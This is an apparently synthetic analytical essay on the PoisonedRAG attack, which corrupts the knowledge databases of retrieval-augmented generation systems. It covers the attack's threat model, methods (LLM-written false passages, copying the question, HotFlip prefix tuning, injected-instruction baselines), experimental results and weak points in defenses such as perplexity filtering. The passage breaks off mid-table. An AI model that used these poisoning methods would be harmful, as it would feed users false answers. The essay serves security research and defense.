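# PoisonedRAG's threat model: the retrieval condition and the generation condition

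## The attacker's goal and the optimization problem

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer a question by looking up relevant texts and giving them to a language model as context. Developers use RAG because a language model on its own lacks information newer than its training data, has gaps in specialist fields such as medicine, and sometimes invents facts. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use it. The texts come from a knowledge database, which might hold Wikipedia articles, news stories or a company's internal documents. The operator can update this database without retraining the model.

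The database also gives attackers a way in, since anyone who can add a text to it may be able to change the system's answers. Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University and Binghui Wang of the Illinois Institute of Technology devised one such attack, PoisonedRAG, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first "knowledge corruption attack" on RAG. They report a 90% success rate with five added texts per question in a database of millions of texts, and they found the defenses they tried insufficient. They list two conditions that an added text has to meet as their major contribution.

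### How a RAG system answers a question

Take the question that Zou and colleagues use as their example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The system answers it in two steps.

The first step, retrieval, uses two encoders, f_Q for questions and f_T for texts (in some retrievers they are the same network). Each turns a text into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The retriever compares the question's embedding with that of every text in the database, usually by dot product or cosine similarity, and returns the k texts with the highest scores. In a clean database, one of these would be a passage naming Sam Altman as CEO since 2019.

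In the second step, generation, the system puts the k retrieved texts and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer, "Sam Altman". In their experiments, Zou and colleagues instructed the model to answer briefly from the retrieved texts and to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer.

The attacker in this example wants the model to answer "Tim Cook", so they add a passage to the database stating that Tim Cook has been CEO of OpenAI since 2024. If the retriever returns that passage and the model bases its answer on it, the user gets the wrong name.

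### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks M target questions and a target answer for each. The attacker succeeds on a question when the system responds with its target answer. Zou and colleagues have in mind target answers such as false facts about people, product recommendations that favor one brand, and false reports that a company is facing bankruptcy.

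The attacker cannot read the texts in the database, see the language model's parameters, or query that model, though they can use a different model to write the malicious texts. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. Zou and colleagues argue that this is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. They also cite the security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it.

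That is stricter than the usual meaning of "black-box." In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes black-box attackers who cannot look inside a model but can send it inputs and study the outputs. With recent techniques, these attackers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while the PoisonedRAG attacker is allowed none. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the difference in a footnote to the first version of the paper and say they keep the term for consistency.

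The threat model does, however, favor the attacker in one respect, by assuming that the attacker knows how the user will word the question. Zou and colleagues do not list this under the attacker's knowledge, but it follows from how they define the goal, because the question the attacker selects and the question the user later types are the same string. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), whose *MIRAGE* attack is designed to work without any knowledge of user queries, classify both the black-box and the white-box PoisonedRAG as dependent on the exact query and call such assumptions impractical. How unrealistic the assumption is probably depends on the question, since there are far fewer ways to ask who runs OpenAI than to ask for advice on a medical condition.

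Later work has mostly kept this threat model. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopts it unchanged. *ToxicRAG* (2026) keeps the same structure, but it states explicitly that the attacker knows the target questions, and it uses only one added text per question.

As for capability, the attacker can add N malicious texts to the database for each target question. They cannot delete or alter the clean ones. Zou and colleagues name three routes:

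- editing Wikipedia pages, when the database draws on Wikipedia;
- posting fake news or hosting malicious websites, when it draws on the open internet;
- using an insider, when it is a company's private collection.

For the Wikipedia route, PoisonedRAG cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied the Wikipedia snapshots that people download to build datasets. Editors revert a lot of vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit rarely ends up in a snapshot. But the snapshot process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Using 18 months of edit history, and without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues calculated that at least 6.5%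 of such edits to the English Wikipedia would make it into the snapshot. They made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed one attempt per article, but left out rate limits and IP bans, which they expect would lower the real number.

The 6.5% figure is closer to a success rate per edit than to a share of Wikipedia that someone could take over at once. Zou and colleagues argue that editing a few documents would be enough, since their attack needs only a few texts. At 6.5% per attempt, getting five separate edits into a snapshot would take around 75 tries, or fewer if the attacker retries on the same pages or fits several passages into one edit. That still looks feasible for a determined attacker, but it is more work than "a few" edits suggests. The figure also applies only to databases built from snapshots. How easily an attacker could edit the databases in other deployments is an open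 question, and *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves aside whether any particular system would give an attacker this kind of write access.

### The objective

With the threat model in place, Zou and colleagues write the attack as an optimization problem:

**maximize over Γ:** (1/M) · Σᵢ 𝕀[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

**subject to:** E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) = Retrieve(Qᵢ, f_Q, f_T, D ∪ Γ), for i = 1, 2, …, M

The symbols mean the following:

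- Qᵢ is the i-th target question and Rᵢ its target answer. There are M such pairs, and Σᵢ adds up over all of them.
- Γ is the set of all malicious texts, N for each question and so M·N altogether. It is the only thing the attacker gets to choose.
- D is the clean database, and D ∪ Γ is the database after the attacker has added the malicious texts.
- Retrieve is the retrieval step, which uses the encoders f_Q and f_T to find the k texts most similar to the question. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of texts it returns.
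- LLM(Qᵢ; E(…)) is the answer the language model gives to Qᵢ with those k texts as context.
- 𝕀[…] is the indicator function, equal to 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The sum counts the target questions for which the system gives the target answer, and dividing by M turns the count into a share. The attacker chooses the malicious texts to make this share as large as possible. The second line leaves every choice of Γ available and specifies which texts the model receives, so the effect of Γ on the answer depends on the retriever.

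The standard way to solve such a problem is to compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the malicious texts would affect the objective, and then adjust the texts in the direction that helps. The first version of PoisonedRAG gives the fullest explanation of why this fails here. Computing the gradient requires the language model's parameters, which the attacker doesn't have and, for closed models such as PaLM 2, has no prospect of getting. Even with the parameters, the gradient could take a great deal of computation, because the model may have billions or trillions of parameters and generates its answer one token at a time.

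The gradient also runs through the retrieval step, and Zou and colleagues point to two obstacles there. Working out how the retrieved set responds to a change in Γ requires the clean texts that the malicious ones compete with, and the attacker cannot see those. Retrieval is also discrete. A text is either among the top k or it isn't, so a small change in its wording usually has no effect at all, until the text overtakes a rival and the set changes abruptly. (The indicator function has the same defect: an answer that is almost the target answer scores 0, like any other miss.)

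The published version leaves out the gradient formula. It makes the points about parameters and computation later, where it explains how to write the misleading part of the text, and adds that a text optimized against one model may not work on others.

### Two conditions in place of one problem

Zou and colleagues therefore fall back on a heuristic. They craft each of the M·N texts independently, for one question Q and one target answer R. They concede that this could be suboptimal and that texts designed with several questions in mind might do better. They then use the two lines of the optimization problem to derive what a single malicious text P has to achieve.

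The constraint gives the *retrieval condition*. The model receives only the k texts that the retriever returns, so P can affect the answer only if it is one of them (P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)). The attacker cannot check this directly because they don't know the clean texts or, therefore, what score P has to beat. They can try to make the embedding of P as similar as possible to the embedding of Q, and rely on that being enough for P to be retrieved.

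The *generation condition* comes from the objective. The attacker wants the model to answer R when P is in the context, but the context will also contain k − 1 other texts that the attacker may not control. Zou and colleagues instead require the model to answer R when P *alone* is its context, which the attacker can test on a model of their own. They reason that a text that produces R by itself also makes R more likely when other texts are present.

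PoisonedRAG calls the retrieval and generation conditions necessary for an effective attack, which is a bit stronger than its derivation supports. At least one malicious text has to reach the model, but the attack can succeed even if some of the N malicious texts miss the top k. The generation condition is even less strictly necessary, because two texts might mislead a model together when neither would do so alone. A text that works alone can also fail when a clean text next to it contains the right answer, which is why the paper claims only that such a text is "more likely" to work with other texts. It seems best to treat the conditions as design targets, each of which an attacker can work on without solving the original optimization problem. Experiments are then needed to show how well the conditions predict success.

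Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A malicious text that only repeated the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" would rank very high in retrieval because it matches the question exactly, but it would give the model no reason to answer "Tim Cook". A persuasive passage about Tim Cook's new job would supply that reason, but it may be less similar to the question than some of the clean passages about OpenAI, in which case the retriever leaves it out.

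Zou and colleagues get around the conflict by giving each job to a different part of the text. They write P = S⊕I, where ⊕ means string concatenation. The attacker first uses a language model to make I, which must satisfy the generation condition. With I fixed, the attacker then makes S, which in the black-box setting is the target question itself. S must bring the *whole* text S⊕I close to the question in the retriever's embedding space while leaving the effect of I on the model intact. The model receives S as well as I, so a badly chosen S could undo that effect.

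PoisonedRAG's terminology changed between versions. The first version, which Zou and colleagues posted on 12 February 2024, has "knowledge poisoning attacks" in its title and uses the terms "poisoned texts" and "effectiveness condition". Their revisions on 11 and 13 August of that year changed these to "knowledge corruption attacks", "malicious texts" and "generation condition", and the 2025 conference paper keeps the August terms. The definition of the generation condition stayed the same.

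### The test bed

The experiments use three public question-answering datasets, each with its own knowledge database: Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Dataset | Where the texts come from | Texts in the database | Target questions answered correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% |
| MS-MARCO | Web documents, collected through Bing | 8,841,823 | 83% |

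Zou and colleagues attacked 100 target questions per dataset, drawn at random in ten rounds of 10 with no question reused. All are closed questions with a specific factual answer, such as "Who wrote the theme song for mission impossible?" GPT-4 generated a wrong target answer for each (here, John Williams instead of Lalo Schifrin), and the researchers checked by hand that it was wrong.

By default, PoisonedRAG uses NQ as the database, the public model Contriever with dot-product similarity as the retriever, and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model that answers. The system retrieves k = 5 texts per question, and the attacker adds N = 5 texts per question, about 0.0002% of the NQ database. The paper also varies these choices, using two other retrievers and seven other language models.

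The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions to which the system gives the target answer, which is the objective function measured in practice. An answer counts as a success if it contains the target answer as a substring. An exact match would be too strict because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. PoisonedRAG reports similar rates for a portion of the answers judged by hand.

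The other measure, retrieval F1, shows how well the malicious texts meet the retrieval condition. It combines precision, the share of the k retrieved texts that are malicious, with recall, the share of the N malicious texts that the retriever returned:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When N = k, precision, recall and F1 are all equal. An F1 of 0.8 means that four of the five retrieved texts are malicious, and an F1 of 1 means that all five are. The default setting therefore favors the attacker, because perfect retrieval leaves no clean text in the context to contradict the malicious ones.

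## The generation condition: a text that produces the target answer

The generation condition requires the model to produce the target answer when the malicious text is its only context. In a real attack, the model will usually read that text alongside others, some of which may be correct. Zou and colleagues expect a text that works alone to move the model toward the target answer in this setting too, but the strength of that effect can't be determined from their reasoning and has to be measured in experiments.

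### Writing and checking the misleading passage

The attacker first creates I, the part of the malicious text that carries the false claim. They could start with arbitrary characters and use gradients to adjust them until a model outputs the target answer. Zou and colleagues avoid gradients here too, because the attacker lacks the model's parameters, the method takes a lot of computation, and text optimized for one model may not work on another.

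PoisonedRAG includes a version of gradient-based optimization as a baseline. It uses GCG, a gradient method that other researchers developed to get around models' safety training, to optimize a string of 40 exclamation marks against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The resulting strings had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1–2%, but the retriever returned almost none of them, so the experiment can't show whether they would have misled the answering model. The concern about transfer between models is reasonable, but this baseline doesn't test it. Zou and colleagues list gradient-based optimization of I as future work.

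PoisonedRAG uses a language model to write I. The attacker gives the model (GPT-4 in the experiments) the target question, the target answer and a limit of about 30 words, and asks for a passage that supports the answer. In the OpenAI example, the model produces a short news-like item about a surprise leadership change in 2024 that makes Tim Cook CEO.

The attacker then tests the passage by giving it to a model as the only context and asking the target question. If the model gives the target answer, the attacker keeps the passage. Otherwise the attacker asks for a new one and tests again, for up to 50 trials. If all 50 fail, the attacker adds the last passage to the database anyway, so the procedure doesn't guarantee the generation condition. GPT-4 runs at a setting that makes its output vary, so repeating the procedure five times yields five differently worded passages.

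The first draft of a text usually works, and few texts need many trials. The average number of queries per text was 1.24 on HotpotQA, 1.62 on NQ and 2.69 on MS-MARCO. These figures presumably count trials rather than LLM calls, since even a text that passes at once needs one call to write it and another to test it. If so, at most 24% of the HotpotQA texts needed a second trial. When Zou and colleagues varied the maximum number of trials, the ASR on NQ was already high with one trial and stopped improving at around ten.

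Which model writes the passage doesn't matter much either. Zou and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with four less powerful models, giving each two worked examples. LLaMA-2-7B's passages did worst, but still reached a black-box ASR of 92% on NQ and 79% on MS-MARCO, compared with 97% and 91% for GPT-4's. Changing the length of the passage had little effect.

The model that checks the passage can differ from the one that later answers the user. By default, GPT-4 wrote the passages and PaLM 2 answered. The black-box attack success rate on NQ stayed between 88% and 97% across all eight answering models, so passages seem to transfer between models, at least when malicious texts fill most of the context.

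### False information and injected instructions

I is a false statement. The attacker could instead write an instruction telling the model to output the target answer whenever the target question is asked. Zou and colleagues used this attack, known as prompt injection, as another baseline, again with five texts per question. It succeeded on 62% of target questions on NQ and 71% on MS-MARCO, well below PoisonedRAG, but the retriever also returned fewer of its injected texts on those datasets. HotpotQA gives a fairer comparison because retrieval was nearly perfect for both attacks. Prompt injection succeeded on 93% of target questions there, and black-box PoisonedRAG on 99%.

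With only one text per question, the order reverses, and an instruction succeeds more often than a PoisonedRAG text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four GPT models in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On NQ, the instruction succeeded on 67–85% of questions and the PoisonedRAG text on 52–69%, even though the retriever found the instruction less often (90% against 99%). An instruction may therefore be more effective at making the model give the target answer when most of the context contradicts it.

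An attacker might prefer false information to injected instructions because it is harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen texts for injected instructions, it caught 95% of them and cut the attack's success rate to 6%. A false sentence about who runs OpenAI has the same form as a true one, so a filter that checks for commands would miss it.

### From "alone" to "among others"

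Zou and colleagues tested the step from one text to several by fixing the context at five texts and varying how many of them were malicious. This takes retrieval out of the picture. The black-box ASRs were:

| Malicious texts among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

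The bottom row is close to the situation in which the attacker checks the passage, because no clean text is present, and the attack almost never fails. In the top row, a single malicious text among four clean ones still produces the target answer about half the time, even though it is outnumbered. This supports the reasoning behind the generation condition, that such a text moves the model toward the target answer. But texts that work nearly every time without competition fail on about half of the questions with it, so passing the attacker's check is a poor guide to how a text will do when it is outnumbered.

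The white-box figures are mostly lower for the same number of malicious texts. With one malicious text, they are 40%, 51% and 35%. In the white-box setting, S is a string of words tuned to the retriever, and Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuning slightly disturbs the meaning of the text. They also suspect that the black-box S, a copy of the question, helps the model connect the passage to what the user asked.

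In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against Llama-3-8B on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ, then repeated the questions on which the attack had succeeded with one injected text at a time. When the attack injected five texts per question, a single text was enough to reproduce the target answer in all 96 successes on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on NQ, so PoisonedRAG's success hardly ever depended on combining texts.

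They also tried to create such cases by injecting texts meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine passage from the database. Of 311 attempts on HotpotQA, 27 produced the target answer, and only 7 of those answers depended on both texts. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, none did. So the generation condition looks close to necessary for this kind of attack, although it is clearly not sufficient.

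A clean text probably hinders the attack more if it states the right answer. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the top five texts did so for each of 50 NQ questions in a system without an attack, and for most questions it was fewer than three. A single malicious text may therefore compete with only one or two texts that state the right answer, while the other clean texts are merely on the same subject. This helps explain why one malicious text can so often produce the target answer. Zhang and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG as effective only when its texts outnumber the correct ones, which seems too strong given their own results with one text.

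In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the share of correct documents affects an attack. They picked 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, swapped the right answer for a wrong one in genuine documents, and mixed these altered documents with correct ones. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 18% of the time. This fell to 8% when two thirds were correct and 2.5% when three quarters were. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 38%, 15% and 8%. These rates are all below the 54% that Zou and colleagues found on HotpotQA with one malicious text in five, but this test was harder for the attacker because every clean document stated the right answer and the models probably knew it already. When Chen and colleagues tested their own attack on biomedical questions, the success of one injected text also fell steadily as they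 added documents that gave the correct answer in different words.

### Why individual attacks fail

Zou and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the model answers from a clean text instead of the malicious one. In one example, the target question was "Who wrote the song what child is this?" and the target answer was John Newton. The malicious text presented Newton as a renowned songwriter with this carol among his successes. The retriever also returned a clean text, which said that William Chatterton Dix wrote the lyrics in 1865, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

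In the second kind, the malicious text itself contains the right answer. When asked to support "sulfate ion" as the name of CH3COO⁻, GPT-4 described a universe with revised chemistry, in which the ion "typically known as the acetate ion" is called the sulfate ion. GPT-3.5 read this and correctly answered "acetate ion". This can happen without any clean text. Zou and colleagues connect it to parametric bias, the influence of what a model learned in training, which here seems to have affected both GPT-4's text and GPT-3.5's answer.

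It is a bit surprising that such a passage gets past the check. It may have been the last of 50 failed trials. Or perhaps the checking model's description of the fictional universe included the sulfate ion, and the check accepted this as the target answer.

The same weakness affects the measurement of the attack. In one malicious text, John Williams had written the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this and added that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. Substring matching counts this answer as a success because it contains "John Williams", but a human reader would not. Substring matching can also miss successes, as when the target answer was "2" and the model wrote "two seasons".

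Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on NQ by judging the answers themselves. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, the ASR fell from 97% to 92%, while for PaLM 2 it rose from 97% to 98%. The largest gap among the ten comparisons was 8 points, which is too small to overturn the main results. However, all of these runs used five malicious texts per question, so the model seldom had much contrary evidence to mention.

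With one injected text, the gap is much larger. Dahal and Xiong counted 64 successes out of 100 on NQ by substring matching. When they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target answer, the count dropped to 42. On HotpotQA it dropped from 60 to 35, though GPT-4o-mini gave no definite verdict on 9 of the answers, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Its definite verdicts matched those of human annotators in 64 of 69 cases. Also, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers already contained the target string before any attack. The rates of 44–54% for one malicious text in five come from substring matching, so they probably overstate how often the model was misled.

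### One malicious text per question

Several later attacks allow the attacker only one text per question, which makes the hard case the normal one. Each of the studies below also ran PoisonedRAG under the same restriction. These are the results on NQ:

| Study and its attack | ASR of PoisonedRAG with one text | How often the retriever returned a malicious text | ASR of the study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
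| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG | 52–69% | 99% | 85–97% |
| *One Shot Dominance*, AuthChain | 44–67% | 97% | 74–81% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 30–46% | 100% | 86–91% |

The ranges cover different answering models. Retrieval was close to perfect in all three studies, so most of PoisonedRAG's failures must have happened at generation.

*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, reports the lowest ASR for PoisonedRAG, between 22% and 46% across all three datasets, even though the retriever returned some injected text for every question on NQ and HotpotQA. The scoring may explain some of the difference from the other studies. A language model judged whether the answer adopted the false claim, and answers that only mentioned it did not count.

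However, the test databases were very small. The NQ database held only 115–127 clean passages and the HotpotQA database 200, while the full collections have millions. The researchers added one malicious text for each of 100 questions, so nearly half of the NQ database was malicious. The retrieval measure counts any injected text, even one written for another question, so a score of 100% on NQ is close to automatic. The small databases also kept the passages that the datasets mark as relevant to each question, so the right answer was probably in the context more often than usual. The answering models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run. The different attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. *ToxicRAG* acknowledges most of these limits. Its exact percentages may not carry over to a full-sized system, but a large drop for PoisonedRAG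 with one malicious text per question is consistent with the other two studies.

A PoisonedRAG passage asserts the target answer but does nothing to counter other answers in the retrieved texts. The newer texts also give reasons to discount the correct answer or to trust the false one more. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with altered documents, adding signs of authority raised the rate at which GPT-4o gave the wrong answer from 2.5% to 46% when three quarters of the documents were correct.

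The generation condition does not distinguish a plain false statement from a text built to beat the correct answer, since both can pass when shown to a model on their own. ToxicRAG and one of the two versions of CorruptRAG still check texts this way, as PoisonedRAG does. Yet with Llama-3-8B on NQ, *ToxicRAG* reports success rates of 32% for PoisonedRAG's texts and 88% for its own.

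## The retrieval condition: getting the text retrieved

The retrieval condition is a requirement about rank. To be among the k texts that the retriever returns, the malicious text P has to score higher than the k-th best of the texts it competes with:

**Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(P)) > s_k**

Sim is the similarity measure, and s_k is the k-th highest score among all the other texts in the database. The attacker can raise the left side by changing P, but the right side depends mostly on clean texts that the attacker has not seen.

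Suppose that k = 3 and the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The scores in this example are invented:

| Text | Similarity to the question (invented) |
|---|---|
| Clean text on Sam Altman's career | 0.82 |
| Clean text on OpenAI's board | 0.79 |
| Clean text on the founding of OpenAI | 0.74 |
| Clean text on other AI companies | 0.66 |
| Malicious passage about Tim Cook, by itself | 0.71 |
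| The same passage with the question in front | 0.88 |

The malicious passage scores below 0.74 by itself, so the retriever returns the first three clean texts. Putting the question in front of the passage raises it to first place, and the retriever no longer returns the text on OpenAI's founding.

The score an attacker needs also depends on how much of the context they want to control. A single malicious text has to beat 0.74 to be retrieved. To fill all three places, the attacker needs three malicious texts that each beat 0.82, the score of the best clean text. When N = k, an F1 of 1 means the attacker has filled every place.

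### Black-box: copy the question

In the black-box setting, the attacker uses the target question itself as S, so the malicious text is the question followed by the misleading passage (P = Q⊕I). Zou and colleagues reason that nothing is more similar to the question than the question itself. The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever the system uses, because any effective retriever should give a high score to a text that repeats the question and then discusses its subject.

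This is a good rule of thumb rather than a guarantee. The question is certain to be its own best match only if the retriever uses the same encoder for questions and texts and compares them by cosine similarity. With the dot product, a text with a longer embedding vector can score higher. The malicious text also contains I, which can move its embedding away from the question's. Still, copying the question helps a lot on some datasets. On NQ, it raised the retrieval F1 from 0.48 with I alone to 0.96.

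The copied question leaves the effect of I intact because it makes no claim that could contradict the false statement, and a question followed by its answer is a normal way to write. When Zou and colleagues put the question after the passage instead, F1 fell only slightly, to 0.95 on NQ and from 0.89 to 0.86 on MS-MARCO.

### White-box: tune the prefix to the retriever

An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can look for a better S than the question. Zou and colleagues write this as a second optimization problem:

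**S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′⊕I))**

- S′ is a candidate for S, and argmax selects the candidate that gives the highest value.
- I is the misleading passage, which stays fixed.
- f_T(S′⊕I) is the embedding of the whole malicious text, and f_Q(Q) is the embedding of the target question.

This problem is much easier than the original one because the attacker can compute the similarity score without the clean texts or the language model that answers, and even small changes in the embedding change the score.

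By default, PoisonedRAG solves it with HotFlip, a method that other researchers developed to fool text classifiers. In outline, it works like this:

1. The attacker starts with the target question as S and computes the similarity score.
2. They calculate the gradient of the score with respect to each token (a word or piece of a word) in S. The gradient gives an estimate of how much the score would change if a different token took its place.
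3. They make a swap that promises a large gain, then repeat the process with the new S.

HotFlip doesn't require the text it produces to make sense. For the target question "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?", the correct answer is March 31, 2016, and the target answer is April 15, 2015. The black-box text opens with the question, while the white-box text in Zou and colleagues' example opens with "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded". Both continue with the same passage, which gives the target answer as the launch date, and GPT-4 gave that answer in both cases. The tuned prefix keeps "when", "se" and "come out" but loses "Apple" and "iPhone", perhaps because the passage already contains them.

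Zou and colleagues also tried TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms so that the text keeps its meaning. Methods of this kind let the attacker tune I as well as S. TextFooler took 64–77 seconds per text, compared with about 26 for HotFlip, because it has fewer replacements to choose from and needs more rounds.

Its texts also did worse at retrieval, with an F1 of 0.91 on NQ and 0.84 on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 in the black-box setting. An attacker with full access to the retriever would therefore have done better to copy the question. Zou and colleagues don't explain this result, which is odd because the search is supposed to start from the question and improve on it.

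### How much access to the retriever helps

These are the retrieval F1 scores for the black-box attack and the white-box attack with HotFlip:

| Retriever and similarity measure | NQ, black-box | NQ, white-box | MS-MARCO, black-box | MS-MARCO, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, dot product (default) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Contriever-ms, dot product | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
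| ANCE, dot product | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Contriever, cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

On HotpotQA, F1 was 1.00 in every case. Copying the question works about equally well with all three retrievers, which supports the idea that the attacker doesn't need to know which one the system uses. Tuning usually adds a few points, but the scores are already high without it.

The cosine row is an exception. On MS-MARCO, its white-box F1 is 17 points below the black-box one, although Zou and colleagues describe the results for the two similarity measures as similar. Their algorithm tunes the texts for whichever measure the system uses, so the gap probably doesn't come from reusing texts tuned for the dot product, which a swap can raise just by making the embedding longer.

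Computing time is a minor difference between the two attacks. Joining the question to the passage takes about a millionth of a second, while tuning a text takes 26 seconds, so an attacker can still tune five texts in a little over two minutes.

Better retrieval also doesn't reliably produce more successful attacks. Zou and colleagues say the white-box attack is more effective in most cases, but its ASR was higher in 11 of their 24 combinations of dataset and answering model, lower in 10 and the same in 3. Many of the differences are only one or two percentage points, which means little with 100 questions.

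The largest gap in ASR was on MS-MARCO with LLaMA-2-13B, where the black-box attack reached 91% and the white-box attack 74%. Tuning had raised the white-box attack's F1 from 0.89 to 0.94, so the loss must come from generation. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that tuning disturbs the meaning of the text. But the white-box ASR was 90–93% for the other seven models on the same dataset, so LLaMA-2-13B may just be unusually sensitive to garbled text.

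HotpotQA gives a cleaner comparison because retrieval was perfect for both attacks. The black-box attack did better there with five of the eight models and worse with two. Once nearly all the malicious texts reach the model, a higher similarity score doesn't help the attacker, but a garbled prefix can still make the attack somewhat less effective.

Tuning the malicious text on the wrong retriever can make the attack less successful. In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against a system that combines several retrieval models, with one malicious text per question and k = 10. They tuned the white-box text on Contriever as a stand-in for the system's retrievers. The untuned black-box text had the higher ASR in 10 of 12 comparisons, for example 29% against 22% on NQ with GLM4-9B.

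Xi and colleagues blame both the mismatch between the retrievers and the flaws that tuning leaves in the language. The mismatch can't be the only cause, because the tuned text also did worse (28% against 35%) when the system used Contriever, the retriever the attacker had tuned it for. But that system then re-ranked the results with a second model, which the attacker hadn't tuned the text for.

### Effects on other questions

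A malicious text retrieved for many unrelated questions would be easier to notice. Zou and colleagues tested how often this happened using 1,000 non-target questions from NQ. In the black-box setting, the retriever returned a malicious text for 0.3% of the questions, and the malicious texts affected 0% of the answers. In the white-box setting, the figures were 0.9% and 0.4%.

These few cases seem to come from shared subjects or keywords. In Zou and colleagues' example, someone asks how many seasons there are of *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, and the retriever returns a malicious text about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars*. Most randomly chosen questions are unrelated to any target question, so we can learn little from the low rates about questions on the same subject as a target.

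### Filtering out unnatural text

Perplexity, a common tool for detecting garbled text such as the white-box prefixes, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Strange text usually gets a high score. Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of all the clean and malicious texts and found that it did not separate them well. A filter strict enough to catch most of the malicious texts would also reject a large fraction of the clean ones.

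For the black-box attack this is unsurprising, since the text consists of an ordinary question and a fluent passage by GPT-4. The white-box texts were only slightly easier to detect, probably because the tuned prefix is short, around nine words in the iPhone example, and the fluent passage after it lowers the average. A filter that scored each part separately might do better, but Zou and colleagues didn't test one.

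PoisonedRAG reports calculating perplexity with OpenAI's cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens but doesn't predict them, so it is unclear which model supplied the probabilities. The result is plausible for the black-box texts, but the white-box result needs a clearer test because fluency can't account for a garbled prefix.

Black-box texts may be conspicuous in a different way, because all five open with the user's exact question. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding more malicious texts raises the risk of detection. A shared first sentence probably raises that risk further.

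### Rewording the question

Copying the question works best when the user types the same words. Zou and colleagues tested different wordings by having GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question. For example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" They present paraphrasing as a defense, in which the system rewords each question before retrieval, but the experiment also tests the assumption that the attacker knows the user's wording.

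| Dataset and setting | F1, original → reworded | ASR, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, black-box | 0.96 → 0.83 | 97% → 87% |
| NQ, white-box | 1.00 → 0.94 | 97% → 93% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 1.00 → 1.00 | 99% → 93% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 1.00 → 1.00 | 94% → 86% |
| MS-MARCO, black-box | 0.89 → 0.70 | 91% → 79% |
| MS-MARCO, white-box | 0.94 → 0.80 | 90% → 81% |

Rewording weakens the attack but is far from stopping it. Even at the lowest F1, 0.70, an average of 3.5 of the five retrieved texts are malicious. With N = k = 5, malicious texts still make up most of the context if one or two of them are not retrieved.

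Paraphrasing the question reduced retrieval of white-box texts less than black-box texts on NQ and MS-MARCO, even though the attacker had tuned the white-box texts to the question's original wording. Tuning brings a text's embedding close to the question's, and a paraphrase with the same meaning should have a similar embedding.

On HotpotQA, the ASR fell by 6–8 points with no loss of retrieval, so some of the effect of rewording must arise at generation. The copied question may help the model less when it no longer matches what the user asked, or some paraphrases may have changed the form of the answer so that it no longer contained the target string.

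### Cutting documents into chunks

Zou and colleagues added each malicious text to the database as a complete entry. Many real systems instead cut documents into chunks of limited length and store each chunk separately. An attacker who hides a malicious text in a longer web page doesn't control where the cuts fall.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, tested PoisonedRAG and three other earlier attacks under these conditions. Their setup is harder for the attacker in several ways:

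| | Zou and colleagues, default | Hu and colleagues, default |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts per question | 5 | 1 |
| Texts retrieved (k) | 5 | 3 |
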